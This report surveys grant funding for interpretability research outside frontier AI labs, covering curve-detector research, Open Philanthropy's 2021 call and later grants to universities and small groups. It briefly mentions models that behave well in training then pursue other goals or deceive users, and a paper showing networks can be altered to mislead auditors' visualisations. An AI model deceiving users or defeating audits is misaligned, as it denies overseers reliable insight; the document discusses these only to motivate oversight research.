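# Grant funding for interpretability research outside frontier AI labs

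## What interpretability research is and who pays for it

Interpretability research studies a neural network's internal computations to explain its behaviour. A neural network is a program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts until the program performs well. Nobody writes those numbers, so nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code to find out why the network gave a particular answer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to reverse engineer a trained network into algorithms a human can understand. Frontier labs (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general AI models) paid for much of the best-known work. Foundations, donor funds and governments have also paid for interpretability research at universities and nonprofits and through shared facilities.

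### An example: neurons that detect curves

Google researchers built InceptionV1 in 2014 to sort photographs into categories. Training adjusted its weights only so that it would give the right category, and curves were no part of the task. Yet some of its neurons respond to curves. A neuron here is a unit that produces one number, its activation, for each patch of the image. It computes

z = b + Σ wᵢaᵢ

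where the aᵢ are the activations of neurons in the previous layer, the wᵢ are the weights on the connections from them, and b is a constant. If z is positive the neuron passes it on (it "fires"), and otherwise it outputs zero.

Cammarata and colleagues, in *Curve Detectors*, examined a family of these neurons and focused mostly on one, number 379 in layer 3b. Its z averages about −200, and it fires in 11% of cases. They first searched for the image that would make it fire as strongly as possible. Every search produced a picture of a curve, even when they rewarded variety. But these searches only covered the strongest activations, and a neuron might respond to something quite different at ordinary levels. So Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing the wrong way. The groups separated cleanly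 by how strongly the neuron had fired.

Many of the images that activated the neuron most were photographs of clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. The formula helps test this because each product wᵢaᵢ is the amount that one earlier neuron added to or subtracted from z. When the researchers turned those products back into pictures, they found the curves in the images. They also drew artificial curves and varied the angle and radius. Some simple drawings raised activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average.

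The evidence that the neuron detects curves has weaknesses. The neuron fires weakly far more often than strongly, and many of the images behind the weak firings show no obvious curve. When the researchers weighted images by how much they contributed to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling mistakes and noise. That is plausible, since some "unrelated" images did turn out to contain faint curves, but the 55% figure does not establish it. Tiny changes to a drawn curve could also change the neuron's response by several standard deviations.

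A second paper, *Curve Circuits* (2021), probably offers the better check. Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues worked out from the weights how the network builds curve detectors out of line and edge detectors, then wrote a small network's weights by hand to do the same thing. The hand-written neurons roughly matched the originals across a range of angles and radii, which would be hard to achieve with a wrong account of the algorithm.

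In interpretability research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as a curve at a certain angle. A circuit is a group of features, and the weights connecting them, that together carry out an identifiable computation. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations to test whether they carry information about some property, such as whether a sentence is true. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it.

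Unlike number 379, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Chris Olah, one of the curve researchers, described a possible reason in *Interpretability*, which Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as part of a call for proposals from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A network may have more features to represent than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping combinations of neurons. This is called superposition. Researchers try to undo the overlap by training a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which splits a model's activations into many features, few of them active at once. The curve neurons in layer 3b of InceptionV1 leave gaps at some angles, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes how SAEs recovered more curve detectors that fill in gaps.

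OpenAI employed at least some of the people who started this line of work. *Zoom In* (2020), the essay that introduced circuits, lists OpenAI as the affiliation of authors including Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter.

### What the work costs

Salaries are the obvious cost. The author credits in *Curve Circuits* give some idea of how the team spent its time: one person traced the line-detecting neurons in detail, several designed ways of displaying weights, and another ran the distributed computing system behind many of the experiments. All this work went into the curve circuit, which is one-millionth the size of a language model with 50 billion parameters. In his text for Bergal and Beckstead, Olah puts the circuit at about 50,000 parameters and calls it the largest anyone had reverse engineered by then.

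At that size, computing time becomes a serious expense. Researchers have to run the model on specialised chips and record its activations, and training an SAE requires doing this over a great deal of text. A university group that could study InceptionV1 on ordinary equipment may have no machine that can hold a large language model.

White-box methods use a model's weights or internal activations, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. Nearly everything in the curve example is white-box, because calculating what made the neuron fire requires the wᵢ and the aᵢ. Companies that sell access to closed models let customers send text and get text back but keep the weights private, so outside researchers work mostly on models whose developers publish the weights. A grant can pay for staff, chips, or a shared facility for inspecting models, such as the US National Science Foundation's.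 It ordinarily cannot buy the weights of a closed commercial model, because those are not for sale.

### Payers and awards

Frontier labs pay for interpretability mainly by hiring people to do it. A foundation gives away a fortune, usually that of one family, and employs staff to choose the recipients. A donor fund pools gifts from several people and has a small group of grantmakers distribute them. One example is the Long-Term Future Fund, which began in 2017 and makes small grants to individuals and new projects. Government agencies spend public money under their own procurement or review rules. Venture investors buy shares in start-ups and hope to sell them for more, so their money is not a grant even when it pays for research.

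Some funders find recipients themselves, while others publish a request for proposals (RFP, or "call"), which describes the work they want and invites applications.

How much the public can learn about what a grant paid for depends on the type of grant. A project grant funds a stated piece of research, so its description normally names the subject. General support is money that an organisation may spend on any of its work. In another field, the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) reports $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 American nonprofits in community services, the arts and local journalism. When an AI safety organisation receives general support, the grant listing may not show whether the money went to interpretability, other research or running costs such as rent.

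A cooperative agreement is a US federal award in which the agency stays involved in the project and releases the money in stages. The announced amount is therefore closer to a maximum than to a guaranteed payment.

### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, comes up more than any other grantmaker in this field. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. The organisation became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). This report refers to grants made before the renaming as Open Philanthropy grants.

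When it announced the change, Coefficient Giving (2025) said that it had started funding AI safety in 2015 and had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away more than $4 billion in total. That total includes money for malaria vaccines, farm animal welfare, housing policy and many other causes besides AI, so it is a poor guide to spending on interpretability.

Coefficient Giving took its new name because it planned to work with more donors. It turned its programme areas into funds that other people can pay into. It had directed over $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, and more than twice that in 2025 by the time it announced the name. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put the outside money at more than $300 million over about two years and reported that most of it went to global health. Unless a grant page indicates otherwise, it is safer to assume that an interpretability grant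 from this period was still mostly Tuna and Moskovitz's money.

### Where "outside the frontier labs" begins

This report covers interpretability research done by people who do not work for a frontier lab and paid for by a funder that neither belongs to a frontier lab nor controls one. That includes a foundation grant to a university group but excludes the work of a lab's own interpretability team, even when the team studies a public network such as InceptionV1.

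Grants from frontier labs to academics are harder to classify, but this report leaves them out of its totals. A professor with such a grant is independent in most of the ways that matter, since she hires her own students and publishes what she likes. But the lab chose her and can stop funding her next year, and the totals are meant to show what gets funded when the labs are not choosing. They also exclude free computing credits and special access to a lab's models. Where a programme mixes a lab's money with a government's or a foundation's, only the government's or foundation's part counts, provided that the funders publish the split.

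The OpenAI Foundation is the hardest funder to classify. It is a nonprofit that gives money to organisations OpenAI does not run, and its plans could well include interpretability. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor announced that it expected to invest at least $1 billion across all its programmes over the following year. One of these, AI resilience, is to include "foundational research" on preventing and detecting safety problems in models. A university lab that won such a grant would reasonably describe it as foundation money.

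It still fails the second condition, because the Foundation controls OpenAI's business. Bret Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, also signed *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's statement on its restructuring, as chair of the OpenAI board. That statement valued the Foundation's shares in OpenAI at about $130 billion and noted that the stake gains value as the company succeeds. (EconoTimes, in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, put the holding at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to further shares.) Wojciech Zaremba, who leads the AI resilience programme, co-founded OpenAI. Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of nonprofits critical of the arrangement, asked in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* whether it was a real foundation or "just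 a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Even if it is a real foundation, a body that controls a frontier lab and holds most of its wealth in that lab's shares is arguably not outside the lab.

This report counts the OpenAI Foundation's grants as lab money. That makes little difference for 2025, when the Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, according to EconoTimes. Nearly all of it seems to have come from a single $40.5 million round for nonprofits in areas such as civic engagement. If the Foundation starts funding interpretability research at universities on a significant scale, excluding its grants will make outside funding look smaller than many recipients would say it is.

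Money from private donors who got rich from AI shares counts as outside funding, because the labs have no say over who receives a particular grant. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, relays a projection by Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list on the stock market. Stan worries that independent scrutiny of the labs would then rise and fall with their valuations, which is a fair worry about how much money there will be.

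### Three ways to count

General support makes a single total misleading, so three totals are more useful. A grant is "named" if its published description mentions interpretability. Let N be the sum of all named grants, Gᵢ the other general support that organisation i received, and sᵢ the estimated share of that organisation's work that was interpretability. The sums include only organisations that did some interpretability work.

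- Narrow rule: N
- Middle rule: N + Σ sᵢGᵢ
- Wide rule: N + Σ Gᵢ

Suppose a nonprofit with ten researchers, three of whom do interpretability, receives a named grant of $1 million and general support of $10 million. The narrow rule gives $1 million, the middle rule $4 million and the wide rule $11 million, an elevenfold spread for one plausible organisation.

The narrow rule is the easiest to check, since anyone can read the grant descriptions, but the result depends on how a grants officer worded them. It leaves out a project devoted entirely to interpretability if the listing reads "AI safety research", yet counts in full a grant that mentions interpretability as one of five topics. The wide rule overcounts, because it treats the salaries of a nonprofit's policy staff as interpretability funding. The middle rule is closest to what most people want to know, but it is the only one that relies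 on a guess, because outsiders have to estimate sᵢ from staff lists and publications, and an organisation can change direction halfway through a grant.

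## Open Philanthropy's 2021 call for interpretability proposals

In October 2021, Open Philanthropy published a call for research proposals on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably try to do what their designers intended, even when the systems are more capable than the designers. Interpretability was one of four research directions in the call. The awards, dated April 2022, totaled about $14.5 million across all four directions, and Open Philanthropy later raised the figure to $16.6 million. Its award listing does not show how much went to interpretability.

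### From draft to deadline

Asya Bergal and Nick Beckstead ran the call. In August 2021 they posted an unfinished draft on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, and asked for comments. Open Philanthropy told readers that it was unlikely to add or remove research directions but would consider any other change. The draft's short paragraph on interpretability already had its final wording. Open Philanthropy had linked detailed documents for only two of the directions, and interpretability was not one of them, so readers could not yet comment on what interpretability projects would have to do.

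Open Philanthropy's draft call offered up to $750,000 over up to two years, with a deadline of 1 December. The final version, *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offered up to $1 million over the same period, with a deadline of 10 January 2022, later extended by a week. Anyone could apply, including people in industry and people working alone. The grants were not renewable, but Open Philanthropy might invite grantees who did outstanding work to apply for larger ones.

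Open Philanthropy asked for a project description of two to five pages, down from a maximum of ten in the draft. Applicants had to outline the steps of the project, describe the result they hoped for, and explain how that result would reduce the chance of power-seeking AI systems depriving humanity of most or all of its influence over the future. They were supposed to focus on the steps and the result, but Open Philanthropy warned that it would examine the explanation critically. The explanation was probably the hardest part for a computer science professor with no background in AI safety.

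The draft application form also limited university overheads (charges for buildings and administration) to 10% of direct costs. A university could add at most $50,000 to a project with $500,000 of salaries and computing. The form encouraged applicants to ask for more computing than academic grants usually cover, which mattered for anyone hoping to study large language models.

Open Philanthropy planned to review proposals in two stages and decide by late March, about ten weeks after the extended deadline. Grantees had to send it a three-page progress report every six months and a final report at the end. The terms did not require anyone to publish these reports, so outsiders have to judge the results from research papers.

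### What Olah asked for

Chris Olah wrote the interpretability text, with some feedback from Bergal and Beckstead. He argued that developers can test a model only for problems they have thought of, which they can then correct using human feedback, and that a model might behave well throughout training and then pursue different goals afterwards. Programmers deal with unforeseen problems in ordinary software partly by reading the code, and Olah wanted researchers to make neural networks readable enough for auditors to do the same.

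He offered some evidence that this could lead to surprising findings. Researchers who examined CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, had found neurons related to religion, pregnancy, mental health and several other personal attributes. They could also see some of the neurons' effects. For example, one related to LGBT topics made the phrase "I feel accepted" more probable. Work on bias in machine learning tended to focus on a few categories such as race and gender, so a standard test might have missed many of these attributes.

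Bergal and Beckstead published Olah's six requirements for a project, which in plainer words were:

1. The research should map a network's parameters to algorithms that people can understand.
2. A rigorous account of a narrow part of a model is preferable to a looser account of the whole.
3. The methods should be able to discover algorithms nobody expected, without assuming in advance what the network computes.
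4. The methods should work on standard, widely used networks.
5. The methods should have a plausible path to a full mechanistic understanding of a network.
6. With enough human effort, the methods should plausibly scale to complete understanding. The work should not grow exponentially as models get larger, for example.

The rule against prior assumptions is probably the most restrictive part of the call. A researcher has to choose a property before training a probe, so the probe cannot reveal one she never thought to look for. The aim of mapping parameters to algorithms also rules out methods that only show which part of an input affected the answer. However, words like "plausible" and "prefer" gave reviewers some discretion.

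Olah added five questions of particular interest for safety: what determines whether a language model produces true or false statements, how far it represents people's mental states, whether it deliberately deceives users, how it stores facts, and how it learns a new task from examples in its prompt. This last process, called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights.

### The aim of understanding one whole network

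Olah's long-range goal was for someone to reverse engineer one modern network completely. He suggested several ways to decide whether they had succeeded, including one that works like a proof by induction. Researchers describe what every neuron detects, then go through the network layer by layer. At each layer, they assume their descriptions of the previous layer are correct and check that the weights turn those features into the ones they described for that layer. The first layer reads the image directly, so if every check succeeds, the descriptions cover the whole network.

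Another test of a theory of how a network works is whether it can explain every weight. InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors, has a neuron that detects wheels and a later one that detects cars. The weights between them should be positive only at the bottom of the image, where cars have wheels. Ideally, researchers would use the theory to predict such weights before looking at them. They could also try to write a working copy of the network by hand, using only the theory.

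Olah thought that researchers had roughly met all three tests for the curve circuit. He estimated that they had reverse engineered about 30% of InceptionV1 by neuron count, and he knew of no other modern network that had been reverse engineered to nearly that extent.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, was enthusiastic about the call but less satisfied with the evidence from an experiment in *Curve Circuits*. Switching off the curve neurons had cut the network's accuracy by 3.3%, and a hand-written replacement had recovered half of the loss. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Christiano (2021) pointed out that the sample was small enough for noise to explain some of this result. A crude replacement might also recover half, if switching neurons off does unusual damage to a network. He suggested that a newcomer could usefully write a replacement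 for the curve detectors that worked at least as well as the original before moving on to another neuron.

### Circuits, scale and polysemantic neurons

Olah proposed three main lines of research. The safest was to find more features and circuits with existing methods, which he recommended to beginners because it reliably produced results. It also let them check more abstract claims about a network against its weights.

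Scaling was harder because the curve circuit was tiny compared with a language model, so Olah asked for structure that would let researchers understand many parts of a network at once. One example is equivariance, as in InceptionV1's families of neurons that detect the same shape at different angles. Once researchers understand one neuron in a family, they largely understand the rest. Olah credited equivariance with simplifying some early vision circuits by as much as a factor of 50. Researchers would need four independent simplifications of that size, multiplied together, to close the millionfold gap between the curve circuit and a model with 50 billion parameters.

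Christiano thought people should mostly stop worrying about scale for the time being. He believed the field had very few examples of really understanding anything, so a better method for large models could wait until researchers were good at understanding small pieces. He also expected that someone could eventually automate the steps a human takes. His emphasis differed from that of Open Philanthropy, which was particularly interested in proposals on scaling. But Olah's preference for rigorous work on a narrow part of a model was already close to Christiano's position, and Christiano described the disagreement as slight.

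The remaining line of research concerned polysemantic neurons, which make a network harder to audit. If a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron, an auditor has fairly clear evidence of bias. But if the first neuron also responds to wheels and trees, and the second also responds to cars and waterfalls, the auditor can conclude much less from the connection between them. Olah asked whether researchers could "unfold" such a network into a larger one whose neurons each had a single meaning. Sparse autoencoders are a later attempt at something similar.

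Christiano doubted that neurons in powerful systems would still have single meanings, and compared them to the transistors in a computer, which have no individual meaning that a person could name. He admitted that he would have predicted the same of existing models and that the curve results were evidence against his view. He thought that even if he was right, researchers could still aim to write algorithms that they understood and that performed as well as the network.

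One of Olah's more speculative suggestions was to study the points at which larger models suddenly become better at a task, which he said researchers "often" observe. A reader on LessWrong, the discussion site where Bergal and Beckstead also posted the text, knew of only a few examples, all from GPT-3. Another reader replied with several more.

### A lab employee as author

Olah worked at Anthropic when he wrote the text. Bergal wrote on LessWrong that she and Beckstead had posted it under their own names so that Olah would not have to answer comments. The by-lines for the other directions in Bergal's *Open Philanthropy 2021 AI Alignment RFP* (2021) name Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor; Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy; and Owain Evans, then at Oxford. Interpretability was the only direction whose main author worked at a frontier lab.

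Open Philanthropy had good reason to ask Olah, because few people were doing this kind of research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes him as one of the first people to try to systematically understand all the pieces of a neural network. Amodei is not a neutral source, but Christiano, who did not work for Anthropic, also gave Olah much of the credit for making him more optimistic about the approach.

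A drawback of the call was that it judged proposals against one researcher's programme. Olah's model of a good project was the Circuits series, which he had helped to write, and Open Philanthropy expected most successful proposals to resemble it. Academics with a different idea of what it means to explain a network had to argue against the call's terms in their applications. Anthropic also stood to gain, because its interpretability team could use whatever the grantees published and might later hire their students. Other labs could do the same, so this is a weak reason for suspicion.

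Anthropic neither supplied nor controlled the funds, but its employee Olah helped decide which projects would qualify. This makes the grants weaker evidence of what outside funders support when labs are not choosing. Open Philanthropy picked the recipients, and it is unclear whether Olah took part in that decision because the award listing does not name the reviewers.

### Which approaches the requirements left out

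Much academic interpretability research begins with a concept people already use and looks for it inside a model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, contrasts this concept-based work with the mechanistic approach, which builds up from features, neurons, layers and connections to find the precise computations that turn inputs into outputs. Olah's requirements favour the mechanistic approach. A researcher could object that concept-based methods are often quicker to apply to a large model, and that a reliable detector for one known danger may be more useful than a complete account of how a network detects curves.

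Hardly anyone made that objection in the public comments on the call. The closest comment came from a reader of the August draft, who asked about alignment research outside deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks. Bergal replied that the call was an experiment and that Open Philanthropy might consider directions that applied equally to other kinds of system. Under the existing directions, it could fund proposals that covered both deep learning and other systems, but would judge them by how well they addressed the problems of deep learning.

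Olah's text did have an answer to the narrower complaint about interpretability. It described Open Philanthropy as "open to other ideas" and suggested, among other things, designing models that are easier to interpret from the start. Yet the closing invitation to send in other projects applied only "if they meet the desiderata in the introduction", meaning the six requirements. On paper, then, applicants could propose new mechanistic methods but would struggle to propose a different goal. (Its 2025 call was much broader, with 21 research areas listed by Open Philanthropy (2025).)

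### Who received the money

The 2022 version of Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* listed 24 recipients and a total of $14,459,002. In March 2024, Open Philanthropy raised the total to $15,700,072 and listed 23 recipients. Five of the 23 had grants for interpretability, and all five worked at universities: Roger Grosse at Toronto, Surya Ganguli at Stanford, Ruth Fong at Princeton, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia and David Bau at Northeastern.

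By 2024, Open Philanthropy had added Ganguli to the list and removed four people, including Monte MacDiarmid and Kevin Wang. The 2022 version had grouped those two with Bau, Belilovsky, Fong and Grosse, and the other two were from other groups. All four people removed had been listed without an institution, while everyone on the 2024 list had one. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the change. It may have moved those grants elsewhere in its records, so the later list is weak evidence that independent researchers lost funding.

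Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* records a further revision in May 2025, which raised the total by $904,665 to $16,604,737 and added a sixth interpretability recipient, Yonatan Belinkov of the Technion in Israel. He was the only new name on the list, so the increase could be the size of his award, but it could equally include extra money for people already listed.

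None of the three versions gives individual amounts or a total for each direction. Open Philanthropy later gave Bau a separate grant of $562,128 over two years, but that is weak evidence of what he received in April 2022. If all 24 people on the 2025 list had received equal shares, each would have had about $692,000, and the six interpretability researchers would have had about $4.2 million together. Adding back the four people missing from that list, and counting MacDiarmid and Wang as interpretability researchers, raises the estimate to about $4.7 million. Under the normal limit of $1 million per proposal, six awards would total at most $6 million.

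The award mentions interpretability, so the narrow, middle and wide counting rules would all include the full $16.6 million. But three quarters of the people on the 2025 list received their money for something else. An estimate of $4 million to $5 million is much closer to what the call contributed to interpretability, although it depends on assuming equal shares.

### What the grantees produced

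The proposals are not public, but some papers acknowledge Open Philanthropy's support. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, Bau and Belinkov, credits an "AI Alignment grant" from Open Philanthropy. They investigated where a language model stores a fact, such as which city a landmark is in. They scrambled the model's internal representation of the landmark's name so that the model no longer gave the right city, then restored the original activations one location at a time. Restoring the activations in certain middle layers brought the right answer back. They then edited the weights in one of those layers, which made the model give a different answer.

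This matches the call fairly well. How models store facts was one of Olah's five questions, the model was a standard one, and the team connected a narrow piece of behaviour to particular weights. The fit is weaker on prior assumptions, because the researchers decided what a fact looks like before searching for it. Finding where a model stores a fact also falls short of describing the algorithm that retrieves it. The team first posted the paper in February 2022, two months before the date of the awards, so the grant is unlikely to have started the project, though it may have paid for revisions or later work.

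Bau's group also credits Open Philanthropy in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), which bears on Olah's question about in-context learning. If a prompt contains several pairs of opposites, a language model will usually supply the opposite of the next word. The group found a small set of attention heads, components that move information between words, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task. When they added up those outputs and inserted the sum while the model was processing an unrelated prompt, the model often performed the task without any examples. This experiment is good causal evidence about a narrow mechanism in widely used models. It does not show how the weights compute the representation, so it only partly meets the requirement to map parameters to algorithms. The acknowledgement does not identify the grant, and by 2023 Bau also had his separate one.

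The work by Belilovsky's group was further from the call. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) studies the technique of searching for the image that makes a neuron fire most strongly, which the curve researchers had used on neuron 379. The group showed that someone could alter a network so that these searches produced misleading pictures while the network still classified images well. They did not reverse engineer anything, so the paper fails the first requirement. It is still useful to anyone trying to meet the other requirements, because an auditor who relies on such pictures needs to know that a model's developer could manipulate them.

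Three papers are a small sample, but none explains a network's parameters as thoroughly as *Curve Circuits* did. Either the reviewers applied the requirements loosely or the researchers, as is common in academic research, moved on to other questions after receiving the money. Either way, the call was more open in practice than its wording suggested.

Other recipients' work is harder to trace to the call. Ganguli's *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023) acknowledges computing support from Google, and funding for Ganguli from the National Science Foundation and the company NTT Research. Grosse's *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) acknowledges Canadian public money and corporate sponsors. The presence of Ganguli and Grosse on the list of recipients is not enough to credit the call with either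 paper.

Even a direct acknowledgement may not show which grant supported a paper. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) acknowledges support from Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's new name, for Belinkov and three co-authors, but does not specify the grant. The paper lists eight other sources of support, including the European Union, the US defence research agency DARPA and Hyundai.

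## Grants to individual researchers, university groups and small organisations

Open Philanthropy also made individual grants for interpretability research outside a call for proposals. David Bau's group at Northeastern University received three, on top of its award under the 2021 call. The first was $562,128 over two years. Open Philanthropy described it as following its April 2022 support for Bau, so it is not part of the call's $16.6 million. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2023) dates that grant to November 2022 and records another $116,072 to employ Sam Marks as a postdoctoral researcher in the lab. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University — Large Language Model Interpretability Research (2024)* records a renewal of $1,095,017 over two years, almost double the first grant.

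The November 2022 grant came seven months after Bau's award under the call, long before most two-year projects would finish. Open Philanthropy already had some results to consider, since his group's study of where a language model stores facts had been public since February. But it probably made the new grant because of what it expected the group to do next, rather than to reward work done under the first award.

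The table lists Open Philanthropy's single grants whose descriptions name interpretability.

| Award date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Northeastern (David Bau) | $562,128 | Interpreting large language models |
| December 2022 | FAR.AI (with Alex Tamkin) | $50,000 | Interpretability research |
| March 2023 | FAR.AI (Alex Tamkin) | $100,000 | A more interpretable kind of network |
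| September 2023 | Northeastern (Sam Marks) | $116,072 | Postdoctoral position in Bau's lab |
| January 2024 | Harvard (Martin Wattenberg, Fernanda Viégas) | $1,000,000 | Interpretability, controllability and safety |
| 2024 | Northeastern (David Bau) | $1,095,017 | Interpreting large language models |
| September 2024 | Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Atticus Geiger) | $737,000 | Research, course materials, mentoring |
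| April 2025 | Stanford (Christopher Potts) | $743,500 | Interpretability research |
| Unconfirmed | EleutherAI (Nora Belrose) | $2,642,273 | Research and hiring over four years |
| Unconfirmed | Leap Labs | $230,000 | Methods that work on any type of model |
| Unconfirmed | Neel Nanda | $70,000 | Independent research |
| | **Total** | **$7,345,990** | |

Some of the dates are less certain. Open Philanthropy mentioned earlier support for FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, in December 2022, which was probably its $50,000 grant. Two other dates come from a secondary database, Longterm Wiki, which lists March 2023 in its *Grant* entry for FAR.AI and April 2025 for Stanford.

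The total is less than half of what Open Philanthropy awarded under the 2021 call, but probably more than the $4 million to $5 million of that money that went to interpretability. None of the dated grants was made after April 2025, so none is under the name Coefficient Giving. Some researchers who would otherwise have sought their own grants may have applied to the much broader 2025 call instead.

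EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies open language models, received 36% of the money. Open Philanthropy gave it the grant so that Nora Belrose could do interpretability research and hire people to help her. Her profile on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists sparse autoencoders for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. The grant probably paid for them, and other researchers can now use them without training their own.

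The projects differ considerably. Wattenberg and Viégas planned to study how far language models have developed internal models of the user and of themselves as distinct agents, according to Good Ventures' *Harvard University — AI Interpretability, Controllability, and Safety Research* (2024). This is close to one of Olah's questions in the 2021 call. Tamkin's larger project aimed to replace the transformer, the design behind the leading language models, with one that is easier to interpret. The work described in Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group — Interpretability Work* (2024) includes teaching materials and a mentorship programme as well as research. For the gift to Stanford, Good Ventures named only the subject and the professor in charge.

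The Leap Labs grant may not belong in the table because it was for "model agnostic" interpretability, and methods that work on any type of model are often black-box methods.

### Grants that are hard to count

Guide Labs, a start-up, received $750,000 over 18 months to develop tools for diagnosing AI errors and guiding models. The narrow rule excludes this grant because Open Philanthropy's description of it doesn't use the word "interpretability", although the company's founders call themselves interpretability researchers. At its product launch, the company offered to identify which part of a prompt and which samples caused a model's error (Guide Labs, 2024). According to Open Philanthropy's description, the tools would be free to the public.

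Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants totalling $1,557,000 to Timaeus, a research organisation, for work on singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning in models where many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. Timaeus uses the theory partly for "developmental interpretability", the study of how structure forms inside a network during training. In its first four months, Timaeus gave talks at DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI and held a week-long conference on the subject in Oxford. It later advertised research and engineering jobs paying $70,000 to $140,000 a year. At the middle of that range, the two grants would cover about 15 years of one person's salary, before computing and other costs.

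Adding Guide Labs and Timaeus to the table would raise the total to about $9.7 million. Adding a single grant to MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, would instead raise it to about $31 million. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* lists the grant as $23,648,000 over two years from May 2025, and the description mentions interpretability only as one of three fields in which MATS offers mentorship. The narrow rule would count the whole grant because of that one mention. Longterm Wiki also marks the record as having failed its source check, which is another reason to keep it out of the table.

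Open Philanthropy also gave Sincxpress Education $30,000 for an online course on mechanistic interpretability and some free YouTube lessons. Longterm Wiki's *Sincxpress Education — Mechanistic Interpretability Course Development* shows that the money came from a call for courses on topics relevant to Open Philanthropy's grantmaking, so it was not a single grant in the table's sense.

### How a grant starts without a call

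Open Philanthropy usually published one paragraph about each single grant, giving the recipient, amount and subject but not how it found the researcher or why it approved the grant. An exception is *Leap Labs Interpretability Research*, which gives an external technical advisor's recommendation as the main reason for the grant. It does not name the advisor, so outsiders cannot check for a conflict of interest.

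Some researchers already had a connection to the funder. Tamkin, who collaborated on FAR.AI's first project and led the second, was an Open Philanthropy AI Fellow, and Bau had received funding under the 2021 call. Outstanding grantees under that call could receive further invitations, and Bau's later grants may have come this way, although Open Philanthropy has not said so.

Giving What We Can's *AI interpretability research at Harvard University* describes how Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, assessed the Harvard group. Longview looked at Wattenberg and Viégas's record and asked other researchers about the quality and likely impact of their work. It then met the pair to discuss how they would spend the money, and considered whether their plans were likely to advance the kind of interpretability that might reduce catastrophic risks. It recommended the grant after comparing it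 with other projects.

This is roughly what a reviewer would do with a written proposal, except that the group did not have to compete in an open round. That saves researchers and funders time, and a good advisor may spot someone who would never have responded to a call for proposals. The drawback is that funders mostly hear about people their contacts already know.

FAR.AI was explicit about this dependence on contacts in its own grant programme. According to FAR.AI's *Grantmaking*, it considered only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it had little capacity to evaluate applications. One grant went to Nicholas Tomlin at Berkeley for work on explaining the decisions of AI systems that play games such as chess and Go better than any human. The programme's money came from a $12 million Open Philanthropy grant, so including both in a total for the field would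 count the same money twice.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund took applications from anyone, at any time, without an introduction. From 2017 until it announced its closure in 2026, it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million and averaging about $42,000, according to EA Funds, which housed it. Most of this funding was not for interpretability.

According to one of its managers in *Closing the LTFF*, the Long-Term Future Fund relied on part-time grantmakers who spent most of their time on the kind of work they wanted to support, such as technical safety research. Applicants therefore had a good chance of being judged by someone who understood their project, though researchers in a small field may also know many of the applicants personally.

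Some grants paid for people to learn the field. Longterm Wiki lists a $70,000 grant from April 2023 for Nathaniel Monson to spend six months moving into alignment research, with a focus on mechanistic interpretability and polysemantic neurons. That is roughly what he might have earned in six months at a well-paid technical job, though it is a large sum for someone still entering the field.

The fund's grants to Jessica Rumbelow and Arthur Conmy are easier to follow, because its managers published their reasons and the early results.

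### Rumbelow's company and Conmy's research

Rumbelow asked for money to start an organisation that would automate interpretability methods for many types of model. She planned to sell commercial applications and use the income to support long-term research. The fund gave her $195,000 in April 2023, citing her doctorate, her publications and some findings that had attracted attention from other AI researchers, as AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Jessica Rumbelow* (2023) records. (The same team made grants under both funds' names.)

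She then launched Leap Laboratories, the start-up that received $230,000 from Open Philanthropy under the name Leap Labs. The two grants totalled $425,000. The only outcome reported in the fund's write-up is the company's launch. That was the immediate purpose of the seed money, but it does not show that the promised system worked or that commercial income ever paid for research.

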